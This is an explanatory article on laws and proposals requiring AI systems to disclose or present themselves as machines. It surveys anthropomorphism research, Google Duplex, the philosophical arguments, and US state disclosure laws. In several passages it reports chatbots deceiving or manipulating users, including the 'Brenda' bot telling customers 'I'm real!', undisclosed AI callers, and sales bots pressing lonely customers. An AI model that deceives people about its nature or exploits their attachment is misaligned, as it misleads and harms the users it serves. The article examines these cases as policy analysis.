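# Laws and proposals requiring AI systems to present themselves as machines

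## What does it mean to require an AI to present itself as a machine?

Some laws and proposals require companies to make it clear to people when they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI) system rather than a human being. They mostly concern conversational systems: customer service chatbots, voice assistants, automated phone callers and companion chatbots, which companies build to sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Machine-like presentation means any design that makes it clear that such a system is not human, through its words, voice, appearance or the feelings it expresses.

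For most of the history of computing, there was little need to require AI to present itself as a machine, because machines could not keep up a varied conversation for long. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. People ordinarily get fluent language only from other people, so they readily assume that it comes from a mind.

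### What a rule can regulate

The simplest rules concern what the system says about itself. An identity disclosure tells the user that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires that people be told this. A reminder is an identity disclosure repeated during use, for example every three hours. An intent disclosure goes further by stating what the operator has instructed the AI to achieve, such as persuading the user to buy something.

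Other rules would change the system's voice, face, name or wording. One proposal would pass AI voices through a ring modulator, an audio effect that makes speech sound robotic. These rules target human-like cues, the features that invite people to treat a system as a person. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) lists many, including speech style, hesitations, names, avatars, emojis and the "typing" indicator that chat programs show before a reply arrives. The word "I" is also a cue, and Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, treats first-person pronouns as a choice that developers could make differently.

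A third group of rules would limit the system's expressions of feeling, affection or need. Such a rule might forbid a companion chatbot from telling a user who is logging off that it will be lonely without them. The line between these rules and rules about wording is blurry, since "I'm sorry to hear that" contains a first-person pronoun and also expresses a feeling.

All of these rules regulate how AI systems are designed. Freire and colleagues distinguish design from anthropomorphism because anthropomorphism happens in the user, who attributes human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Even if a legislature bans a humanlike design cue, it cannot stop someone from seeing a person in plain text.

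### Three harms

The most obvious harm is deception about who is speaking. Someone who mistakes an AI caller for a human may say things they would not say to a company's software. An identity disclosure, if the person notices and understands it, corrects that mistake.

Overtrust is a different problem. It means trusting a system more than its reliability or purpose warrants, which people can do even when they know it is an AI. Overtrust leads to overreliance, which means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates the two because trust is a state of mind, while reliance is something people do, sometimes for other reasons, such as saving time.

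*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people followed AI advice over experts' recommendations, even when the AI advice contradicted clear evidence and harmed them and others. These people already knew the advice came from a machine, so they would have learned nothing new from a label saying so.

Efforts to reduce overreliance can also lead people to reject AI advice that is correct, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls "under-reliance." The paper reserves "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Somebody who accepts every answer from an accurate system will score well without having that ability. A machine-like voice that made people discount everything they heard, right or wrong, would not produce appropriate reliance either.

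Users can also become emotionally dependent on an AI system, needing it in a way that harms the rest of their lives. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that linked heavy chatbot use with loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for the pattern. The link is only an association, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Some users also report benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts. A disclosure rule would not necessarily prevent dependence, because someone who opens ChatGPT every evening for company can know that it is software and may still come to depend on it.

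Manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons, can play a part in all of these harms. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argued that a clearly labelled chatbot can still lead users to believe in a sentient mind behind the words, and that a business can exploit the resulting bond to sell them things. The report is advocacy, but its logic holds, since a sales chatbot could open with an honest label and then plead with a lonely customer to stay.

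The table sets out how each kind of rule would have to work against each harm. Most of the cells are hypotheses that need testing.

| | Deception about who is speaking | Overtrust | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saying** (disclosures, reminders) | Corrects the false belief directly | Works only if people trust an AI less once they know it is one | Works only if knowing, or hearing it again, weakens the attachment |
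| **Appearing** (voice, face, name, wording) | Signals the machine throughout, even to someone who missed the opening statement | Works if the human-like cues were producing the excess trust | May make the system less inviting as a companion |
| **Expressing** (feeling, affection, need) | Helps little, since a curt human and a machine can write alike | Works if warmth was lending the answers credibility | Removes the statements that most directly invite attachment |

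The middle column is less certain than it looks. Dohnány and colleagues note that there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier for a chatbot to sway. One study they cite, which used a general knowledge task, found that seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. If this holds more widely, people could still trust a system too much because it seemed intelligent, even if it had a flat voice and no name.

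### Why people respond socially to machines they know to be machines

Disclosure rules rest on the assumption that people who know they are talking to a machine will treat it as one. Some have doubted this since the 1960s.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that conversed through a typewriter. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it according to a template, and rejoined the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the word between "you" and "me" and return "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it made a neutral remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. The best-known version imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, chose that setting because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming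 ignorant about boats. The patient assumes the question has a purpose and, in Weizenbaum's account, supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that his program ELIZA was not human, so they were plainly deceived about who was speaking. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) used the more famous case of his secretary to show how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. She had watched him build it over a long period and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room.

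This is only one anecdote, and she may just not have wanted her employer to see what she typed. Even so, later researchers made it their model case of the "ELIZA effect", in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. Weizenbaum responded by writing a new version of the program that exposed its misunderstandings instead of concealing them. When asked for the area of a ball, it first displayed its assumption that a ball is a sphere and waited for the user to confirm it. This was also a way of presenting the program as a machine, though one that current debates rarely mention, and it addressed users' overtrust rather than the program's identity.

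In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments on how people treat computers. Their theory, "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers. Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested a rule of politeness, that people judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks them than when a third party does. A computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Heyselaar (2023) recounts in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that students who answered on the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 from those in the other room. The program had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer", so nothing in the set-up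 encouraged the students to think of a person.

Byron Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly people, behaved socially, so the brain reacts to social signals before any question of belief arises. This reaction differs from anthropomorphism in the sense of a conscious belief that the machine has human qualities. The difference matters to lawmakers because a disclosure corrects beliefs, and it may not change the reaction if the reaction does not depend on a belief.

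The original experiment had only ten people in each group. When Heyselaar repeated it with 132 participants, both groups gave an average score of 5.7, and the politeness effect was gone. She concluded that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new to people. She also suggested that participants may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite in both rooms. Both of her averages are close to the original's polite score, as that explanation would predict, but comparing Stanford students of the 1990s with Dutch participants three decades later provides only weak evidence for it.

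A desktop quiz program is a poor stand-in for a modern chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in August 2026, accepts the failed replication but still expects the theory to apply to chatbots, because they are newer and give richer social cues. This expectation has not yet been confirmed. Evidence from related cases is mixed. In *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work showing that politeness declines faster over a conversation with AI than over one between two people. People therefore do respond socially to machines in some settings, but the response is weaker and less stable than their response to a human being.

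Language may be what sustains the impression of a mind even when people know they are talking to a machine. Reinecke, who works on these questions at Oxford, points out that even babies who cannot yet speak take communication as a sign of an agent, something that acts for its own purposes. She recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included chatting with LaMDA, a language model then in development, to check it for discriminatory speech. He became convinced that it was sentient, though he already knew everything a disclosure could have told him about its identity. Freire and colleagues make a more cautious, general claim that knowing a system is computational "may be insufficient" to stop people responding as if it had a human-like mind.

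### Google Duplex

The issue reached the wider public in May 2018 through a phone call to a hair salon by Duplex, a Google system that rang businesses to make appointments for users. In the company's announcement, *Google Duplex*, Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained how they had made it sound natural. They added hesitations such as "hmm" and "uh", which covered the joins between pieces of generated speech and signalled that the system was still processing. They also tuned the timing, so that the system answered a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second and sometimes waited longer before replying to a complicated sentence. They were vague about disclosure, writing that transparency mattered and that Google would experiment "with the right approach over the coming months".

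Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex calling a salon and a restaurant at the company's annual developer conference. The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the performance "horrifying". She objected separately to what the system said, which included no disclosure, and to how it sounded, with its added "ummm" and "aaah".

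On 10 May, two days after announcing Duplex, Google promised to design the feature "with disclosure built-in" and to make sure that the system identified itself. When Google demonstrated Duplex to reporters in late June, the system said "I'm Google's automated booking service" and gave notice that it would record the conversation. It then used the filler word "Um" before asking for a table on Saturday.

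## Why do some people want AI systems to look and sound like machines, and why do others object?

Once Duplex had introduced itself as an automated service, an attentive listener would know that a machine was calling, even if it said "Um." Some people would say that Google had done enough, and others that it should also have removed the "Um." Which view is right depends on why machines should present themselves as machines, and supporters of such rules give at least five reasons.

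### A right to know who is speaking

Some people argue that a designer who hides the fact that an AI system is a machine wrongs the people who deal with it, even if the deception does them no harm. On this view, people are entitled to know facts about the other party that would affect how they deal with it, including whether it is a machine.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, turned this into a proposal for a law in *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015). The law would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers partly to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle carrying a red flag. Walsh thought the act was too restrictive, but he agreed that the public "had a right to be forewarned of potential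 dangers".

Some of his examples involve no danger. He suspected that most online poker players would want to know, for fairness, if an opponent was a bot. He also preferred to know whether a person or a program had written what he was reading, because that would probably affect his emotional engagement with the text.

A group of British academics had already drafted a milder rule in 2010, at a meeting held by two public research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted the group's five principles. The fourth forbids deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users and adds that robots' "machine nature should be transparent". The group accepted that a robot might give an impression of real intelligence, and thought this sometimes desirable, but wanted a guarantee that anyone could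 "lift the curtain", perhaps by reading a bar code or looking the robot up in a register. Walsh's proposal goes further because it requires the machine to announce itself rather than leaving people to check.

The drafters also considered how robots would affect people. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled "striking unanimity" among the academics that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to invest their identity in machines.

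One objection is that a clear sentence at the start of a call satisfies a right to know, so that right gives no reason to change the voice that follows. Walsh's comparison with toy guns partly answers this. A Californian law of 2004 prohibits displaying them in public unless they are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real guns. A distinctive voice could similarly alert someone who missed the announcement. But this justifies making the voice only as distinctive as it must be for people to tell what they are dealing with. Walsh also accepted that society might repeal his law once AI systems became normal, which makes more sense for a warning about a new hazard than for a right.

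### Counterfeit people and social trust

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that much more was at stake. Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, compared AI systems that pass for human with forged money. John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the simplest version of the argument:

1. States ought to punish the forging of money severely, because it undermines social trust.
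2. Counterfeit people are like counterfeit money in the important respects.
3. So states ought to punish the making of counterfeit people severely.

Danaher thinks this version leaves too much out, because Dennett also feared for human freedom. In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, Dennett argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that fake people can confuse citizens, exploit their fears, and talk them into policies that make them still easier to manipulate. Even if people learned to expose the fakes, he expected enormous damage to trust. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He also called for watermarks like those that protect banknotes, and "horrific penalties" for disabling them.

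*Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) questioned Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money. By Schliesser's account, forgery mainly harmed the sovereign, who needed to control the currency in which people paid taxes, and forged coins sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were short. He also warned that fear of deception can itself damage trust, if governments respond with so much surveillance that they close down networks that depend on openness. The history weakens Dennett's analogy but not his forecast about trust. The warning about surveillance applies more to policing watermarks than to having a chatbot say that it is a machine.

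A greater difficulty is that the argument concerns machines that pass for people. A chatbot that has a warm voice but is honestly labelled as a machine is not a counterfeit person. Dennett did give a reason to worry about labelled systems too, when he wrote that the inclination to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". If he was right, much of the danger would remain even with a label, but it would no longer come from counterfeiting.

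### A commercial means of influence

In a report for Public Citizen, Claypool argues that labelling a system as a machine does not stop a business from exploiting users' attachment to it. He says human-like features make people like a system, trust it and comply with its requests, whether or not it deserves that trust. He concludes that the law should restrict these features as well as require disclosure.

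Some of the report's examples involve plain deception. "Brenda", a property company's chatbot, told customers "I'm real!" when they asked. Other examples would remain a problem even if the system were labeled as AI. The head of a firm selling drive-through chatbots boasted that its system "upsells in every order", and Claypool pointed out that such a system can remember all of a customer's past orders and push harder than a low-paid worker would. His ten proposed policies would restrict human-like avatars, emojis and the word "I", and ban companies from marketing human-like AI to children. They would also require persuasive systems to carry disclosures of their intent, and require repeated reminders that AI is incapable of emotion, empathy and understanding.

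Claypool objected to human-like features that add little or no usefulness but can make people believe a system has human qualities it lacks. He did not consider all human-like design abusive. A satellite navigation device, for example, reads directions aloud in a human-like voice because drivers need to watch the road.

A critic could answer that charm is an ordinary part of selling, and that the law should target manipulation directly. A text-only chatbot that exploits a customer's depression does more wrong than one with a cartoon face that sells train tickets. Claypool's list includes a ban on exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, and if that ban worked, there would be less need to regulate pronouns and faces. His best remaining defence is that a regulator can spot an emoji more easily than an intention to exploit. Even so, his argument depends on human-like features being what makes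 people comply. Most of the market research behind the report predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to today's systems.

### False impressions of consciousness

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies are close to building systems that seem conscious. He expects many people to believe the illusion and start campaigning for AI rights and even citizenship, which he considers dangerous. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he says companies should therefore build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI". He thinks it should not claim to feel emotions such as guilt or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live independently of people.

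This rule is mainly about expression. A chatbot could call itself an AI in every message and still break the rule by begging a user not to delete it.

Luccioni and Marcus made a related complaint in 2023 in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*. They were less concerned about campaigns for AI rights than about people who treat a chatbot as a trustworthy authority, follow its bad medical advice or become attached to it. People can share that worry whatever they think AI systems might one day deserve.

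In a newspaper column the following month, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), Suleyman called debates about whether AI can be conscious "a distraction". Yet if belief in AI rights is dangerous because it is false, someone has to show that it is false. If the belief would be dangerous even if it were true, companies that made their AI systems seem like machines would be hiding those systems' real interests. Suleyman could reply that companies should avoid building the traits that make AI seem conscious, so that there is nothing to hide. This assumes that removing the signs of consciousness also removes any consciousness behind them.

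### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV (2026) argues on religious grounds that societies should protect human faces and voices, and that doing so protects human beings. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, he calls faces and voices sacred because God gave them to us and they reveal each person's unique identity. He argues that AI systems intrude on human relationships by simulating faces, voices, empathy and friendship. In his view, people who replace others with such systems build "a world of mirrors" and lose the chance to encounter someone different from themselves.

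His practical requests are more modest. He asks for clear marking of AI-generated content, education, and regulation that can protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. He does not ask for robotic voices, and says the task is to guide innovation rather than stop it.

People have long imitated faces and voices in theatre, puppetry and animated film without any obvious insult to human dignity. A synthetic voice that isn't modelled on a real person doesn't take anyone's identity, so the claim about identity is strongest against copies of real people, which Leo also condemns. To object to an ordinary voice assistant, he has to rely on the claim that machines are replacing human company, which a secular reader can judge on the evidence.

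A robotic voice might not help much even if Leo is right about this. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants liked human-like qualities such as emotional resonance, but they also valued constant availability and unlimited tolerance, which no human friend can offer. Leo complains that chatbots are always present and accessible, and a rule about voices would not change that.

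### What human-like design offers

The most practical objection is that human-like interfaces are useful. Most people already know how to hold a conversation, so an interface that works this way opens the technology to people who could not otherwise use it. A rule that removed natural cues would harm those people most. *Intelligence test*, an article in the trade magazine The Engineer, argues that robots assisting people will need gesture, gaze and facial expression to make interaction natural and safe. Some supporters of machine-like presentation partly agree. Walsh conceded that robots pretending to be human might make better carers and companions for the elderly, and Boden and colleagues welcomed robot toys that comfort people who cannot keep pets.

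But a system can be comforting or easy to use without seeming human. Paro, a robot seal that carers have tried with dementia patients, has no human face and does not speak. A person who cannot use a keyboard can give spoken commands to a system that answers in a flat voice. The objection is therefore an argument against broad rules, and its strength depends on how much less comforting or usable machine-like versions are in practice.

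Others object that such rules would restrict adults who know what they are choosing. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, note that liberal societies let adults smoke cigars and eat a whole packet of biscuits in one sitting. If someone understands that a companion chatbot is software and still wants it to sound affectionate, the state needs a strong reason to interfere. They suggest that the law might allow such systems to be sold to adults if clearly labelled, and prohibit sales to children.

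They recognise that this freedom has limits. Attachment can harm third parties, as when a parent pays for a chatbot's luxury features with money needed for a child's emergency dental care. Claypool would add that a choice is less free when the product relies on reactions people can hardly control. Even so, respect for choice is a strong reason not to impose one robotic style on every adult. It also supports identity disclosure, because people cannot knowingly choose a machine they mistake for a person.

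Labels might also stigmatise useful systems. If people read "AI" as a warning, they may avoid a good service or hide that they use it. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which Replika users hesitated to tell others about their relationships with the chatbot, and in which ChatGPT users were accused of laziness or dishonesty. This supports the objection only indirectly, because the stigma fell on the users and did not come from a label. And if people would refuse a service once they knew it was AI, hiding that fact deceives them into using it. Stigma is a better reason to word labels neutrally than to omit them. It may also be a reason to repeat them less often, since reminders might hurt isolated users too.

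### Emotional alignment, and the problem of forced denials

Schwitzgebel and Sebo's main proposal is "emotional alignment", the idea that developers should design AI systems to prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' real capacities and moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. Users "overshoot" when they react to a system as if it matters more than it does, and "undershoot" when they react as if it matters less.

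For a system that is only a sophisticated tool, this principle has largely the same implications as a rule requiring machine-like presentation. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a non-sentient AI, one that feels neither pleasure nor pain, with an expressive face and voice and a label that reads "I am not sentient". A user might believe the label and still feel that somebody is there, so they consider the design flawed in at least one respect, though possibly acceptable overall. They exempt fiction and role-play if the user's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

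The principle no longer supports machine-like presentation if an AI system does have moral status. In another of their examples, a company houses a sentient AI with human-like needs in a bland box. The AI yearns to live, but it can only warn that deletion will cancel ongoing tasks and ask for a Y or an N. The plain interface would be misleading, and even a user who had been told that the AI was sentient might delete it for a trivial reason.

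Nobody can yet say with confidence which AI systems, if any, have an inner life. The law should not make companies state as fact what nobody knows, as a compulsory "I cannot feel anything" would. Claypool's proposed reminders about emotion and empathy are open to this objection, but "I am an AI" is not, because it is true whether or not the system has feelings.

People who want chatbots to deny having feelings can say the chance that present systems feel anything is too small to mention, and that hedging would encourage the illusion Suleyman fears. They can also cite Luccioni and Marcus, who pointed out that chatbots contradict themselves when asked whether they understand language, so their reports about themselves don't settle the question. That is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's claim to suffer, and an equally good reason not to treat its scripted denial as evidence.

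Schwitzgebel and Sebo want language models to express uncertainty about their moral status and explain why it is uncertain. They would also give faces and voices more readily to systems that are more likely to matter morally. Freire and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that emotional alignment requires a reasonably confident judgement of a system's moral standing, and that without one, designers should avoid interfaces that encourage users to infer that a system is sentient.

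People disagree partly about which mistake would be worse. Treating machines as if they matter morally when they don't could divert care and money from people and animals, while failing to recognize machines that do matter could mean neglecting large numbers of them. For now, Freire and colleagues' advice seems the safer of the two for faces and voices, because designers can leave out a human-like cue without making the system assert anything, but the advice doesn't support a compulsory denial.

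### Which arguments depend on evidence about effects?

No experiment could refute the claim that people have a right to know they are dealing with an AI. If a trial found that identity disclosures did not change what people believed or bought, Walsh could still hold that people were entitled to the information. Experiments also could not refute the arguments from the sacredness of faces and voices or the freedom of informed adults, or the objection to forced denials.

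Dennett's argument works only if fake people erode trust or distort politics. Claypool's works only if human-like features increase compliance, and Suleyman's only if expressions of feeling spread a belief in AI consciousness. Leo's warning about lost human company is also a prediction. On the other side, those who defend human-like interfaces have to show that machine-like ones are harder to use or less comforting, and those who fear stigma have to show that labels drive people away from systems that would have helped them. Emotional alignment needs a moral argument as well as evidence, because experiments can show which voices and faces produce which feelings but not that feelings ought to fit their object.

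The right to know is the only argument for regulation from which a secular lawmaker can derive a clear rule without relying on empirical evidence. It requires little more than that AI systems disclose what they are in a way people notice. The case for stricter rules, such as requiring AI voices to use the ring modulator that Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed, depends mostly on claims about how human-like features affect people.

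## What do bot disclosure laws in the United States require?

Most American disclosure rules are state laws, and they differ mainly in when they require disclosure. California's oldest law applies only when a company intends to deceive someone. Utah generally requires disclosure only if the customer asks. Maine's rule applies when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. New York requires companion chatbots to identify themselves even when users already know they are talking to a chatbot.

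### Bots that deceive people to sell things or win votes

California's governor signed the state's bot disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 1001*, in September 2018, four months after Google demonstrated Duplex. It took effect in July 2019. In *I Am Robot*, the law firm Perkins Coie described it as the first regulation of its kind in the country.

The ban is narrow. Under the wording in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person or company breaks the law only if all of these are true:

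- It uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
- It intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- Its purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- It wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A company can legally hide that its bot is a machine, as long as it isn't also deceiving people about the content of the bot's messages. For example, a property company's chatbot called "Brenda" told customers "I'm real!" If everything Brenda wrote about the apartments was true, the company could argue that it had deceived nobody about the content. A prosecutor could reply that "I'm real!" was itself part of the content. The argument would be about the company's state of mind, which is hard to prove.

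The law also has a safe harbour under which a company that discloses the bot is not liable. The disclosure has to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with, but the law doesn't specify its wording or timing, or require it to be repeated. The law also doesn't limit how aggressively the bot can sell after the disclosure.

The law covers only online communication, so it would not have applied to Duplex's phone calls. It also does not apply to a bot that pretends to be human to keep someone company or collect their personal details, unless a sale or a vote is also involved. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on California's other consumer laws.

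A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have rewritten California's law. Its proposed definition of a bot, given in AGORA's *California AB 410*, included any automated account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being". This would have shifted the law's focus from the company's intentions to the impression its bot makes. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*.

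### Consumer rules in Utah, Maine and Colorado

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, covers businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers. If a customer asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, the business must tell them, though since a 2025 amendment the request has to be clear and unambiguous. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose the AI even if nobody asks, but since 2025 only in "high-risk" interactions, such as when the AI collects health information and gives advice that people may rely on for important decisions. A business is safe from penalties under these rules if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it.

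Requiring bots to identify themselves only when asked spares other users a notice they don't need. But the people who most need the information are the least likely to ask, because they are sure they are talking to a human. Utah set a stricter rule for mental health chatbots in a separate 2025 law, HB 452. They must identify themselves before a person first uses them, when the person returns after more than seven days, and whenever the person asks.

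Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) summarises Maine's LD 1727, which took effect on 23 September 2025. A business must give a clear and conspicuous notice if its AI could lead a reasonable consumer to think that they are dealing with a human, even if the customer doesn't suspect that it is a machine. Nobody has to prove that the business meant to deceive, so the owner of a chatbot like Brenda would face much more legal risk in Maine than in California.

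The Maine rule also lets businesses choose between labeling a humanlike chatbot and building one that no reasonable person would mistake for a human. A telephone agent with an unmistakably robotic voice, for example, might need no label. This is one of the few places in American law where machine-like design could replace a disclosure, although the law does not require such a design.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, made disclosure the default. Businesses would have to tell every consumer who interacted with an AI system that it was AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. In 2025, the legislature postponed this duty from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite of the act.

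Colorado's position on chatbots in late 2026 is clearer from a separate law, HB 1263, which the governor signed that year. It takes effect in 2027 and requires disclosure to all users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the state's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August that may shape enforcement.

### AI voices on the telephone

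Federal law covers calls that use AI-generated voices. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The FCC was responding to automated calls made that January, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary.

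That act already restricted calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices. Callers generally need the recipient's consent, and they must state at the start who is responsible for the call. Someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

The ruling does not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated, though the FCC proposed such a requirement in August 2024. A caller with consent can use a perfectly human-sounding voice and name the company behind the call without saying that no person is speaking. Callers need consent whether the synthetic voice sounds flat or lifelike. The consent rule mainly protects home lines and mobile phones, so a Duplex call to a salon's landline would probably fall outside it.

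### New York's law on AI companions

These rules all deal with brief encounters in which a person might mistake a bot for a human. New York's 2025 law on AI companions addresses longer relationships, in which the user may already know that the companion is a machine.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion, meaning the company that provides it, to tell users clearly and conspicuously, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the beginning of any interaction, though not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The rule has applied to both adults and children since 5 November 2025. It contains no "reasonable person" test, so an operator must give the notice even if everyone knows its product is an AI.

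State assembly member Alex Bores explained the purpose of the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people can know something is an AI and still start treating it as if it had emotions, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Experiments can test his prediction that repeating what people already know would weaken their attachment to the AI.

The law covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the exclusions include systems that businesses use solely for customer service and systems used primarily for research or technical assistance.

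Only the state can enforce New York's AI companion law, and users have no right to sue under it. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations.

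California's definition concerns what a system can do, while New York's concerns what it is designed to do. The difference matters for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people use for both work and company. California excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, and an assistant that people also use for company does not easily fit that exclusion. In New York, the assistant's provider could argue that it is primarily a tool, or that it doesn't ask unprompted emotional questions. California also excludes some video game characters, as well as smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

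Unlike New York's rule, California's disclosure rule for the general public requires an operator to give notice that a chatbot is artificially generated and not human only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. The legislature did not explain how to apply this test. It is unclear whether the reasonable person should have read the app store description, or whether to judge the chatbot by its first message or by a later one in which the character describes its childhood. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to give the notice even if they expect many customers to realise the chatbot is a machine, because they risk being sued. If companies follow that advice, more Californians will see a notice than the law requires.

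Operators have stricter duties towards users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are interacting with AI, even if no one would mistake the chatbot for a human. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, they must also remind these users that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Neither duty applies if the operator does not know the user's age, which gives operators little reason to find out. All users must be able to see a warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

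People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They must show an injury, and it is hard to say what injury a missing label causes someone who already knew the chatbot was software.

Both states require notices about what the chatbot is, and neither makes companies state that it has no feelings.

### One evening under three laws

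Suppose someone chats on a companion app from 6:00 to 11:30 p.m. without a break. The company advertises the app as an AI companion. The character remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted how the user is coping with a breakup, and suggests a paid subscription at 10:00 p.m. The table shows which notices each state's law would require if the chat took place there in late 2026.

| Law | Adult user | Fifteen-year-old whose age the company knows |
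|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 1001** | None, but a clear notice would protect the company | The same |
| **California, SB 243** | None, unless the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | A disclosure that it is AI, and a reminder by 9 p.m. |
| **New York, 2025 law** | A notice at 6 p.m. and a reminder by 9 p.m. | The same |

The subscription offer is the only part of the evening that SB 1001 could cover. Even then, the company would violate the law only if it hid the chatbot's identity in order to deceive the user about what the chatbot was saying. That would be difficult to show when the company's own advertisements call the product an AI.

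If the character claimed at nine that it was really a woman typing in Ohio, the adult would have a better argument under SB 243 that the character could mislead a reasonable person. The company would then have to give one clear notice, but it still wouldn't have to repeat it every three hours.

New York's rule gives the most predictable result, with everyone receiving two notices. The next reminder would be due at midnight, after the user has left. A short break might change this, because neither state's disclosure provision specifies how long a pause must last to end a "continuing" interaction. If closing the app for ten minutes restarts the clock, someone in New York could chat from 6:00 to 8:50 p.m., take a ten-minute break, and chat until 11:30 p.m. after seeing only the opening notice.

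### California's rewrite for 2027

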